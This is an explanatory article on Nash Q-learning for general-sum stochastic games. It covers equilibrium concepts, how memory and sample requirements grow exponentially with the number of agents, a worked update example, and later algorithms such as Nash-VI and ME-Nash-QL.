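# Nash Q-learning and the cost of learning equilibrium values with many agents

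## Background: stochastic games, joint actions and Nash equilibrium

In reinforcement learning, a program (an agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Q-learning is a standard method for one agent, and Nash Q-learning extends it to several agents that act at the same time and have different goals. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, describe an agent that keeps a value estimate for every combination of the agents' actions. It updates those estimates on the assumption that everyone will play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. The number of estimates grows exponentially with the number of agents, and finding an equilibrium can be computationally hard even with two agents.

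### Q-learning with one agent

The single-agent method assumes a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise its total discounted reward, in which a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by taking the action with the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ in each state $s$.

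Q-learning estimates $Q^*$ from experience, with no model of how the states follow one another. In the version that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, analysed, the agent observes $s$, takes $a$, receives a reward $r$, arrives in $s'$, and changes a single number:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\bigr]$$

This step, called a backup, replaces the entry with a weighted average of its old value and a target. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the weights. Suppose the entry is 4, the reward is 2, the best entry at $s'$ is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the entry becomes 7.5, and the other entries don't change.

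The method stores only a table with $|S||A|$ entries. Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The proof also relies on an easily overlooked condition built into the MDP, that the same action in the same state has the same distribution of rewards and next states on every visit. Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this condition excludes other agents that adapt.

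### Several agents at once

A stochastic game, or Markov game, generalises a Markov decision process (MDP) from one agent to $n$. In each state, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the joint action $\vec a = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$ determines each agent's reward $R_i(s,\vec a)$ and the probabilities of the next state. If each agent has $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^n$ joint actions. Each agent maximises the discounted sum of its own rewards. A stochastic game with a single state is a repeated matrix game.

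Each agent could run Q-learning on its own actions and treat the others as part of the environment, but the value of its actions would then depend on how the others act. A small game from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) shows this problem. Two agents have two actions each, and both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. There is one state and no future to consider, so the value of an action is its expected reward. If agent 2 picks its first action with probability $q$, agent 1's first action is worth $10q$ and its second is worth $10(1-q)$.

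While both agents explore at random, $q$ is one half and both of agent 1's entries drift towards 5. In Claus and Boutilier's runs, once play had settled on a match, the entry for the matching action tended to 10 and the other to 0. Only agent 2's behaviour had changed, so a table over agent 1's own actions has no fixed target while agent 2 is still learning.

A table over joint actions would hold four numbers here (10, 0, 0 and 10), and they are correct however agent 2 plays. With more than one state, though, indexing the table by joint action fixes only the first of two faults that Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) identify in the shortcut in their critical survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The first fault is that the entries ignore what the other agents do. The second is that the maximum over one's own actions is no longer a sensible value for the next state. That value depends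 on how all the agents will play there, so the learner needs an assumption about their play, and Nash Q-learning assumes they will play an equilibrium.

None of this means that independent learners must fail. They lose the convergence guarantee, which is a different thing. In the matching game Claus and Boutilier's independent learners coordinated quickly, ending on each of the two matches in about half the trials, and learners with joint-action tables did only somewhat better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts independent learning as simple and scalable, while warning that its assumption of a stationary environment is false. The difficulty also disappears if the other agents stop learning. Suppose each of them follows a Markov policy, one that depends only on the current state and possibly the time step. Then the remaining agent faces a stationary environment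 again, and *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) notes that it always has a best response that is itself Markov. (A stationary policy is a Markov policy that ignores the time step.)

### Stage games and their equilibria

At any moment, each agent's joint-action table has one entry for every joint action in a given state. Together, the agents' entries for that state are the payoffs of a one-shot game, called the stage game. Because the entries already include future rewards, one can treat them as immediate payoffs in separate matrix games, one per state, as Littman did for two opposed players. Valuing a state then means solving its stage game.

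How hard that is depends on how the agents' interests relate. In a two-player zero-sum game, as Hu (1998), in *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, puts it, the two rewards always sum to zero, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game they can sum to anything, which makes zero-sum games a special case. The matching game is general-sum with no conflict at all. The game known as Chicken has some conflict and some common interest (agent 1's payoff comes first):

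| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 yields** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Agent 1 dares** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is a strategy that earns an agent as much as possible given what the others play. In a Nash equilibrium, all agents choose independently and each plays a best response to the rest. Chicken has two pure equilibria, in which each agent takes one action for certain. In one, agent 1 dares and agent 2 yields. Agent 1 would drop from 5 to 4 by yielding, and agent 2 would drop from 1 to 0 by daring. In the other, the roles are swapped. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent randomises, yielding with probability one half. Against an opponent who does this, yielding earns (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and daring earns (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so neither agent can do better by changing strategy.

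The game in this state therefore has three equilibria, worth 5, 1 and 2.5 to agent 1. The state has no unique Nash value until we specify an equilibrium selector, a rule for picking one of them. The agents must also pick the same equilibrium, because if each plays its part in the one it prefers, both dare and get 0.

Other games have no pure equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to some reply, and the only equilibrium gives each action probability one third. The same problem arises in Littman's two-player soccer game on a 4×5 grid. Ordinary Q-learning learns deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in that game has a perfect defence. The two policies Littman trained with Q-learning never scored against challengers trained to beat them.

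Two weaker kinds of equilibrium drop the requirement that agents choose independently. Imagine a mediator, something like a traffic light, that draws a joint action from a known distribution $\mu$ and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if no agent gains by departing from the action recommended to it. Write $u_i$ for agent $i$'s payoff and $a_{-i}$ for the actions of the others. Then for every agent, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

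$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i,a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i',a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\bigr] \le 0$$

Suppose the mediator in Chicken assigns probability one third to each joint action except the one where both agents dare. An agent told to dare can infer that the other will yield, so it gets 5 by daring and would get 4 by yielding. An agent told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so it expects 2.5 from either action. Neither can gain by disobeying, and if both comply, each averages 10/3. Their total of 6⅔ is higher than in any of the three Nash equilibria. No pair of independent strategies could produce this distribution, since two agents who each dare some of the time will sometimes dare together.

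A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is weaker than a CE. Each agent must choose, before hearing its recommendation, whether to follow the mediator or play a fixed strategy, and the condition is only that no agent gains by choosing the fixed strategy. The CCE inequality therefore also sums over the agent's own recommendations $a_i$. Adding up the CE inequalities gives the CCE inequality, so every CE is a CCE. Every Nash equilibrium is a CE because the agents randomise independently, so a recommendation gives an agent no information about the others. Together these give the nesting Nash ⊂ CE ⊂ CCE, which *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games* (2022) states for general-sum stochastic games.

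Every CCE of Chicken is also a CE, because each agent has only two actions, and committing to one changes what the agent does only when the mediator recommends the other. Rock-paper-scissors has a CCE that is not a CE. Suppose the mediator picks one of the three ties with equal probability. Agents that follow the recommendations expect a payoff of 0. An agent that commits to any one action in advance wins, draws and loses equally often, so it also expects 0, and the distribution is a CCE. It is not a CE, because an agent told to play rock knows its opponent was told the same and can win by playing paper.

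All three definitions carry over from a single stage game to the whole stochastic game, with policies in place of actions and long-run values in place of payoffs.

### Where the method came from

Shapley introduced stochastic games in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), call them the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that an equilibrium in stationary strategies exists in the two-player zero-sum case. Fink later extended the proof to many players and general-sum rewards, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. A Nash learner therefore always has an equilibrium to learn, though there may be more than one.

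Littman brought stochastic games to reinforcement learning in 1994, with a learner for two-player zero-sum games that replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with a worst-case value. He left out the general-sum case because he had nothing concrete by the deadline. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he calls that case "really really really subtle" and doubts that it can be meaningfully solved.

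Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method for learning equilibrium values in two-player stochastic games. Their learner keeps one table for its own values and another for the other agent's, since finding an equilibrium requires both sets of payoffs. They proved that the method converges under specified conditions and recommended it for games with a unique Nash equilibrium. For games with several equilibria, they wrote that it must be combined with other techniques. Their 2003 article extended the method to $n$ agents.

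### Storage, computation and samples

Nash Q-learning requires three separate resources: memory, computation and samples. Each joint-action table has $|S||A|^n$ entries to store, and the updates involve solving a stage game. The learner must also observe enough plays for its table entries to become accurate.

In 1994, Littman was already concerned about computation because his zero-sum learner solved a linear program in its innermost loop and would typically need many steps. General-sum games are harder to solve than linear programs. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists computing a Nash equilibrium in these games as PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have solutions but no known polynomial-time method, and it includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. So even when two agents' tables fit easily in memory, their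 stage games can be hard to solve in the worst case.

A correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, since linear programming finds either in time polynomial in the size of the stage game. The storage requirement stays the same because the stage game still has $|A|^n$ cells. More memory would not reduce the number of samples needed, since each play updates only one entry in each table and the learner has to return to every entry many times before its value is reliable.

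## Counting what a Nash Q-learner must store

A joint-action table has one entry for each joint action in each of the $|S|$ states. With $n$ agents that each have $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^n$ joint actions, because each additional agent multiplies the count by $|A|$. The table therefore has $|S||A|^n$ entries. If the agents have different numbers of actions, $|A|^n$ becomes the product of those numbers, and *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022) gives the count in this form. For example, three agents with 2, 3 and 10 actions have 60 joint actions.

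One table isn't enough, because solving a stage game takes every agent's payoffs. In the setting that Hu studied, agents can't look up each other's payoff functions, so a learner facing one other agent keeps a second table and fills it from the rewards it sees that agent receive. With $n$ agents the same reasoning gives $n$ tables:

$$\text{entries per learner} = n\,|S|\,|A|^n$$

This count assumes that every agent can see every other agent's rewards. A learner that sees only its own rewards has no data for the other $n-1$ tables.

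Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021) give the same count for Hu and Wellman's algorithm in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, and one of their own algorithms avoids the factor $n$. Their learners consult an advisor, an outside source of recommended actions. The algorithm that evaluates the advisor computes the value of the next state by assuming that every agent will follow the recommendations there. A learner therefore doesn't have to work out what the other agents would prefer, so it keeps only its own table, with $|S||A|^n$ entries. The table still covers joint actions because the advisor recommends an action to every agent and the learner has to score the combination.

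The factor $n$ also disappears in some games. In a two-player zero-sum game, agent 2's table is agent 1's with the signs reversed. If all agents always receive the same reward, their tables are identical. The factor $|A|^n$ remains in both cases.

### When learners can share tables

If $n$ learners each keep a full set of $n$ tables, the system holds $n^2$ tables. Most of them may be duplicates. The learners all compute the same updates if they see the same states, joint actions and rewards, start from the same initial values, and use the same learning rates and equilibrium selector. Learner 1's table for agent 2 then always matches learner 2's table for itself. In that case, a simulation on one computer can keep a single set of $n$ tables for all the learners to read. Learners on separate machines need their own copies unless they communicate.

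Different equilibrium selectors are enough to make the copies diverge. Suppose the next state's stage game is Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, and each learner selects the equilibrium that gives its own agent the highest payoff. Learner 1 then values that state at 5 for agent 1, while learner 2 values it at 1 for the same agent. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, their targets for the same entry of agent 1's table are 4.5 and 0.9. The two copies disagree after a single backup, and merging them would change the algorithm.

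### Linear, polynomial and exponential growth

Subramanian and colleagues describe the storage as "linear in the number of states, polynomial in the number of actions", with exponential growth as agents are added, and attribute the same result to Hu and Wellman. An example with 1,000 states, 5 actions per agent and 8 bytes per entry shows how different these are:

| Agents | Joint actions | Entries in one table | Entries per learner | Memory per learner |
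|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 400 KB |
| 3 | 125 | 125,000 | 375,000 | 3 MB |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3.1 million | 15.6 million | 125 MB |
| 8 | 390,625 | 391 million | 3.1 billion | 25 GB |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9.8 billion | 98 billion | 781 GB |

The figures in the last three columns grow linearly with the number of states, so doubling the states to 2,000 doubles each of them. Adding an eleventh agent instead multiplies the joint actions by 5 and adds another table, so the memory grows 5.5-fold to 4.3 TB.

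For a fixed number of agents, storage is polynomial in the number of actions, but the polynomial has degree $n$, so storage can still grow quickly. With two agents, going from 5 actions to 10 multiplies the storage by 4. With ten agents, it multiplies the storage by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, from 781 GB to 800 TB. How finely the actions are divided (how many speeds a simulated car can pick, say) has a large effect on storage.

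By comparison, reducing the other factors helps little. The nine-agent learner's tables take up about 141 GB. If the learner needed only one table instead of $n$, a computer with just enough room for those tables could handle ten agents (78 GB) but not eleven (391 GB), so removing the factor $n$ makes room for one more agent. Storing each entry in 4 bytes instead of 8 wouldn't make room for any more, since each extra agent multiplies the storage by more than 5.

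### States that multiply with the agents

The example keeps the number of states at 1,000 regardless of the number of agents. This is often unrealistic, because the state usually has to record something about each agent, such as its position.

Take a 3×3 grid on which each agent occupies a cell of its own and can move in four directions. The first agent can be in any of 9 cells, the second in any of the remaining 8, and so on:

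| Agents | States | Joint actions | Entries in all $n$ tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 16 | 2,304 |
| 3 | 504 | 64 | 96,768 |
| 4 | 3,024 | 256 | 3.1 million |
| 5 | 15,120 | 1,024 | 77 million |

Storage grows by a factor of 33,600 when the number of agents rises from two to five. The extra tables account for a factor of 2.5, the joint actions for 64 and the states for 210. The states contribute more than the joint actions even on this tiny board, and the gap widens on a larger one. On a 10×10 grid, each new agent multiplies the number of states by nearly 100, but the number of joint actions still only by 4. Storage is linear in the number of states, but that number is itself exponential in $n$.

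The number of states can also grow because agents remember what the others did. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a study of algorithmic collusion, describes a set-up where the state is the list of all players' most recent actions, so $|S| = |A|^n$. With 15 actions and two players, there are 225 states. An ordinary Q-learner, whose table covers only its own actions, then has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. A Nash Q-learner would need 225 × 225 = 50,625 entries in each of two tables. With three players, the ordinary learner's table grows to 50,625 entries, while the Nash learner's three tables grow to a total of about 34 million. If the agents remember the last $L$ rounds instead of one, the number of states rises to $|A|^{nL}$.

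Ordinary Q-learning avoids the factor $|A|^n$ that comes from the joint actions, but if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents, so does the storage that both ordinary Q-learning and Nash Q-learning need.

### Every entry needs visits

The stored values are useful only if they are accurate, so the learner must try each of the $|S||A|^n$ combinations of state and joint action many times. Keeping $n$ tables instead of one requires no extra plays, because each play updates all of them at once.

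In the running example with five agents, there are 3.1 million combinations. A simulator that runs a million plays a second could try each one a thousand times in 52 minutes, if it could jump to any state. With ten agents, this would take 113 days. A program could save memory by creating an entry only when a combination first occurs, but the saving shrinks as exploration proceeds, and the program would have no estimates for combinations that haven't occurred.

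Each additional agent in a stochastic game enlarges the space that the learner must explore. By contrast, *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) points out that when several agents explore copies of the same single-agent Markov decision process, performance improves with their number.

Hu and Wellman's convergence result applies in the limit of infinitely many plays. Later work bounds the number of plays needed, usually for games that last $H$ steps per episode with rewards between 0 and 1, so that an agent's total reward is at most $H$. The value of a state then depends on how many steps remain, so the learner needs a separate table for each step, which multiplies the storage by $H$. The goal is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium, which for two players means that the amounts they could gain by deviating add up to at most $\varepsilon$.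 The worst-case bounds below leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting how long a run will take.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) analyses optimistic Nash Q-learning, a variant for two-player zero-sum games. The learner stores an upper and a lower estimate for each entry, which start at $H$ and 0, the largest and smallest possible totals. Each backup adds a bonus to the upper target and subtracts it from the lower one. After $t$ visits to an entry, the bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Rarely tried joint actions keep a high upper estimate, so the learner tends to try them. The method needs about $H^5|S||A|^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while earlier methods needed a further factor of $|S|$.

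Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, reduced the power of $H$ with Nash-VI, a model-based method. It estimates the probabilities of the next state and plans with them, whereas Q-learning works directly on values. In the zero-sum case, Nash-VI needs about $H^3|S||A|^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is within a factor of $|A|$ of the lower bound for any method, about $H^3|S||A|/\varepsilon^2$. For $n$ players and general-sum rewards, they also proved a bound of $H^4|S|^2|A|^n/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for finding a Nash equilibrium, a CE or a CCE.

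Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) lowered this bound further in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their multi-player algorithm needs about $H^4|S||A|^n/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where each sample is a single play. An episode contains $H$ plays, so the algorithm needs about $H^3|S||A|^n/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, a factor of $H|S|$ fewer than Liu and colleagues' bound.

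Li and colleagues' theorem bounds regret, here the largest amount any agent could have gained by deviating, summed over all episodes. Dividing the bound by the number of episodes shows that the policies played during learning were close to equilibrium on average. This equilibrium is a CCE by default. A Nash solver can be used instead, but computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in the worst case.

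The bound also takes effect late. In Li and colleagues' two-player theorem, the full requirement is

$$\frac{H^4|S||A|^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^7|S||A|^2}{\varepsilon}$$

plays, and their multi-player proof contains a matching second term. The first term is the larger one only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/H^3$. With ten steps per episode, that is an error of one thousandth in a game where an agent's total reward can reach 10. At an error of 0.1, the second term is 100 times the first. Nash-VI has a threshold of its own, and in the two-player case it is the higher of the two when $|S|$ exceeds $H^3$. Li and colleagues consider this the common situation and give Go as an example, with $2^{361}$ states. A game of that size does satisfy the condition, but nobody could store a table for it. In the running example, with 1,000 states, the two thresholds are equal at $H = 10$, and for longer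 episodes Nash-VI's is lower.

A simulator that can start from any state removes the need to explore, but the number of samples required still grows exponentially with the number of agents, a problem called the curse of multiagents. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* analyses the most direct approach, which samples every combination of state, joint action and step equally often, builds an estimated game from the results and solves it. About $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ draws per combination are enough, which is 1,000 draws for $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ (a tenth of the largest possible total). The running example then takes 250 million draws with two agents, 31 billion with five and 98 trillion with ten.

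All these methods have a factor of $|A|^n$ because they estimate a quantity for each joint action. The lower bound for two-player zero-sum games contains $|A|$ where the joint-action methods have $|A|^2$, so a method that avoids estimating a quantity for each joint action could need fewer samples. For Nash equilibria of general-sum games, however, every method needs exponentially many samples in the worst case.

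### Memory beyond the table

Some methods need far more memory than their value tables. Li and colleagues compare memory use for two-player zero-sum games, where one table of values serves both players. Their own method is Memory-Efficient Nash Q-learning (ME-Nash-QL). In the table below, $T$ is the total number of plays. The last column applies the formulas to the running example with 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, so $T$ is 10 million. It assumes 8 bytes per number and again omits constants.

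| Method | Numbers stored | What takes the space | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-VI | $\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert^2H$ | A model of the game | 2 GB |
| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert^2T$ | Policies from all past episodes | 2 TB |
| ME-Nash-QL | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert^2H$ | The value tables | 2 MB |

Nash-VI's extra factor of $|S|$ comes from its transition model, which records how often each possible next state followed each combination of state, joint action and step. This takes up to $|S|$ numbers per combination, whereas a value table stores one. The full factor applies only if almost any state can follow any other. On a grid, where a move can lead to only a few neighbouring positions, a program can store only the nonzero counts.

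The surplus in optimistic Nash Q-learning comes from storing what an agent needs to play the policy that the guarantee covers. Learning itself requires only two value estimates, a visit count and a policy entry for each combination. But the guarantee that Bai and colleagues proved applies to a mixture of all the policies the learner used during training, not to the final policy. To play this mixture, an agent picks a past episode at random and acts as the learner would have acted at that point in training. After each step, it switches to a randomly chosen earlier episode in which the same joint action occurred in the same state at the same step, and continues with that episode's policy.

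Using the result therefore requires keeping the old policies. Each policy has $|S||A|^2H$ entries, and the number of episodes times $H$ is $T$, so storing one policy per episode takes $|S||A|^2T$ entries. Each play changes the policy in only one state, so storing a log of the changes instead would remove the factor $|S|$. The log would still grow for as long as training continued.

ME-Nash-QL avoids both problems because it builds no model and outputs a single Markov policy. At each visited state, it computes a CCE from the upper and lower estimates and uses each player's marginal distribution as that player's policy, which drops the correlation between players. This works in a two-player zero-sum game because the marginals of a CCE form a Nash equilibrium. For example, the rock-paper-scissors CCE described earlier picks one of the three ties at random, so each player's marginal gives every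 action probability one third, which is the game's Nash equilibrium strategy.

ME-Nash-QL also splits the value of the next state into a reference value and a correction so that it needs fewer samples than optimistic Nash Q-learning. Soon after the upper and lower estimates for a state come within 1 of each other, the algorithm freezes the reference. It can then average the frozen part over all the data it has collected, and the correction adds little noise because it is small. Li and colleagues' final guarantee is for the policy from the episode with the narrowest gap between the upper and lower estimates at the initial state. The program can therefore keep the policy with the narrowest gap so far and overwrite it when a later episode has a narrower one.

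The formula $|S||A|^2H$ omits a sizeable constant factor. For each combination, ME-Nash-QL stores six value estimates, a visit count, bonuses, and running averages of values and of their squares. These are more than a dozen numbers, so the 2 MB in the table is nearer 30 MB or 40 MB in practice, which is still a small fraction of what the other two formulas give. Sample efficiency matters too. Even for a single agent, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* lists as an open question whether model-free methods can keep their memory advantage while matching the sample efficiency of model-based methods in every regime.

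Li and colleagues call their memory use "essentially unimprovable" for a learner that stores the Q-values. A table of $|S||A|^2H$ unrelated numbers takes that much space whatever the algorithm does with it, but a learner doesn't have to keep such a table. V-learning doesn't, although its output is another mixture of past policies and its memory grows with $T$. A Nash equilibrium in stationary policies also takes less space than the Q-values, since it consists of one probability for each agent, state and action, or $n|S||A|$ numbers. For ten agents in the running example, that is 50,000 numbers, or 400 KB, while the learner's tables take 781 GB.

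A CCE for many agents can't in general be stored so compactly, because it may stop being an equilibrium if the agents choose their actions independently. In the correlated equilibrium of Chicken given earlier, each agent dares a third of the time. If the agents did this independently, each could gain by always daring, since daring would earn 10/3 and yielding would earn 3. The agents therefore have to store the joint distribution, with up to $|A|^n$ probabilities per state. The multi-player version of ME-Nash-QL also keeps separate value estimates for each agent, so its tables have $n|S||A|^nH$ entries. With ten agents and ten steps per episode, the running example needs 7.8 TB to store just one number per entry.

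## Carrying out one Nash Q-learning update

After every play, a Nash Q-learner changes one entry in each of its $n$ tables. The entry is an estimate of a Nash Q-value. *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025) defines this as the discounted reward an agent can expect if the agents take a given joint action now and all follow a Nash equilibrium from the next step onward. Write $P(s'|s,\vec a)$ for the probability of the next state and $V_i^*(s')$ for agent $i$'s long-run reward from $s'$ under that equilibrium. Then

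$$Q_i^*(s,\vec a) = R_i(s,\vec a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\vec a)\,V_i^*(s')$$

The learner knows neither $P$ nor $V_i^*$, so it replaces the average over next states with the next state it observed, and $V_i^*$ with the value of an equilibrium of the current stage game at that state.

### The steps in order

1. Fill all $n$ tables with starting values, such as 0.
2. In state $s$, choose an action. It can be the agent's own part of an equilibrium of the stage game at $s$, or an exploratory action.
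3. Observe the joint action $\vec a$, every agent's reward $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and the next state $s'$.
4. Read every entry for $s'$ from all $n$ tables. These are the payoffs of the stage game at $s'$.
5. Compute a Nash equilibrium of that game and each agent's expected payoff in it.
6. Back up the entry for $s$ and $\vec a$ in each table.
7. Lower the learning rate for that entry, move on to $s'$ and return to step 2.

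The backup in step 6 is the same for every agent $i$ from 1 to $n$:

$$Q_i(s,\vec a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,\vec a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r_i + \gamma V_i(s')\bigr]$$

$$V_i(s') = \sum_{\vec b} \pi_1(b_1)\cdots\pi_n(b_n)\,Q_i(s',\vec b)$$

Here $\pi_j(b_j)$ is the probability that agent $j$ plays $b_j$ in the equilibrium from step 5. The probabilities multiply because the agents randomise independently. The learning rate $\alpha$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ work as they do in ordinary Q-learning. With one agent, the equilibrium is the best action, and the formula becomes the ordinary Q-learning backup.

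A simple way to lower the learning rate is to set $\alpha = 1/k$ on the $k$th visit to an entry, which meets Watkins and Dayan's conditions. This requires one visit count for each state and joint action, which all $n$ tables can share. If the episode ends at $s'$, there is no next game to solve. In that case, Ding's (2026) pseudocode for two-player zero-sum games, in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the reward alone as the target.

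If play stays in the same state, so that $s' = s$, the backup changes the game that the learner has just solved. The program should therefore compute all $n$ values before it writes any of them.

### One update by hand

Suppose two agents with two actions each have just arrived in $s'$. Agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column, and the tables hold these entries for $s'$ (agent 1's comes first):

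| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

The game has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell one of the agents would gain by switching actions. Each agent must therefore randomise, and it will only do so if both its actions have the same expected value.

Let agent 1 play row 1 with probability $p$. Agent 2 then expects $2(1-p)$ from column 1 and $2p$ from column 2. These are equal at $p = 1/2$, where each column is worth 1. Let agent 2 play column 1 with probability $q$. Agent 1 then expects $3q$ from row 1 and $1-q$ from row 2. These are equal at $q = 1/4$, where each row is worth 0.75. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, and the state is worth 0.75 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2.

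The joint action that led to $s'$ had old entries of 2 and 1, and it earned rewards of 1 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the update is

| | Target | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.675 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.675 = 1.8375 |
| **Agent 2** | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 |

All other entries stay the same. If agent 1 had used the largest entry in its own table for $s'$, as a single-agent learner would, its target would have been 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. But agent 1 gets that 3 only if it plays row 1 and agent 2 plays column 1, and agent 2 prefers column 2 when agent 1 plays row 1.

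### What the learner has to observe

Agent 1 needs agent 2's table even to work out its own strategy. The probability $p = 1/2$ came entirely from agent 2's payoffs. If agent 2's entry for row 2 and column 1 were 6 instead of 2, agent 1 would have to play row 1 with probability 3/4, even though its own table was unchanged.

The state's value also depends on agent 2's table. If agent 2 preferred column 1 whatever agent 1 did, agent 1 would play row 1 and get 3. If agent 2 preferred column 2 instead, agent 1 would play row 2 and get 1.

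To update these tables, the learner must see the state, everyone's actions and everyone's rewards. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, call the ability to see the other agents' actions and rewards perfect monitoring. A simulator can easily provide it. Firms competing on price, however, can often see their rivals' prices but not their profits.

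A learner that can't see the other agents' actions doesn't know which entry to update. If agent 1 knows only that it played row 1, the reward could belong to either of two cells. If agent 1 sees agent 2's actions but not agent 2's rewards, it can update only its own table. If it leaves agent 2's table at 0, agent 2 appears indifferent between the columns, so any mix of them could be part of an equilibrium, and the stage game above has equilibria worth anything from 0.75 to 3 to agent 1. The solver will return one of these equilibria, and the backup will use its value with no indication that the choice was arbitrary.

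Hu proposed a weaker solution concept for agents that have to form beliefs about each other. In a conjectural equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs match what happens, so no agent has a reason to change its strategy or its beliefs. Nash equilibrium is a special case. An agent can reach a conjectural equilibrium and still be wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise.

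### A variant that uses only the agent's own rewards

*Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games* (Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida, 2023) describes an update that doesn't require observing the other player or computing an equilibrium. Each player sees the shared state, its own action and its own reward, and keeps a table over its own actions only. At each step it plays a strategy that is optimal according to this table and uses that strategy's value at $s'$ in its target.

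Medhin and colleagues allow the strategy to be mixed, but an average of table entries can't exceed the largest entry, so the method is ordinary Q-learning, run by each player separately. Their new result is a proof that if both tables satisfy the corresponding fixed-point equations, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the full game. In the stage game above, for example, a table over agent 1's own actions would hold 0.75 for both rows if agent 2 played column 1 a quarter of the time. The maximum of that table is the same Nash value that the full method found by solving a game.

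It is less certain that the players reach such a point. The paper's main theorem states that the tables converge in every two-player game with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, but the proof has a gap. It shows that the entries stay bounded and that the squares of their changes have a finite sum, then concludes that the entries converge, which doesn't follow. For example, the sequence $\sin(\ln t)$ has both properties, since its steps are at most about $1/t$, but it oscillates between −1 and 1 forever.

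Mixed equilibria are a particular problem because each player's optimal strategy is a single action unless two entries tie exactly. The theorem guarantees convergence only for some subsequence of the strategies, but even a subsequence of pure strategies can't have a mixed limit. So if the players repeatedly faced the stage game above, whose one equilibrium is mixed, they could approach that equilibrium only if their entries tied exactly.

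For Q-learners with no information about each other, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) lists convergence to Nash equilibria only for two-player zero-sum games and two-player partnership games with countably many equilibria.

The experiments by Medhin and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they mostly don't test the hard case. Their random test game has 10 states, with 5 actions for one player and 7 for the other. Player 2's reward is 80% player 1's reward and 20% independent noise, which gives a correlation of about 0.97, so the players' interests nearly coincide. The equilibrium shown for one of the states is pure.

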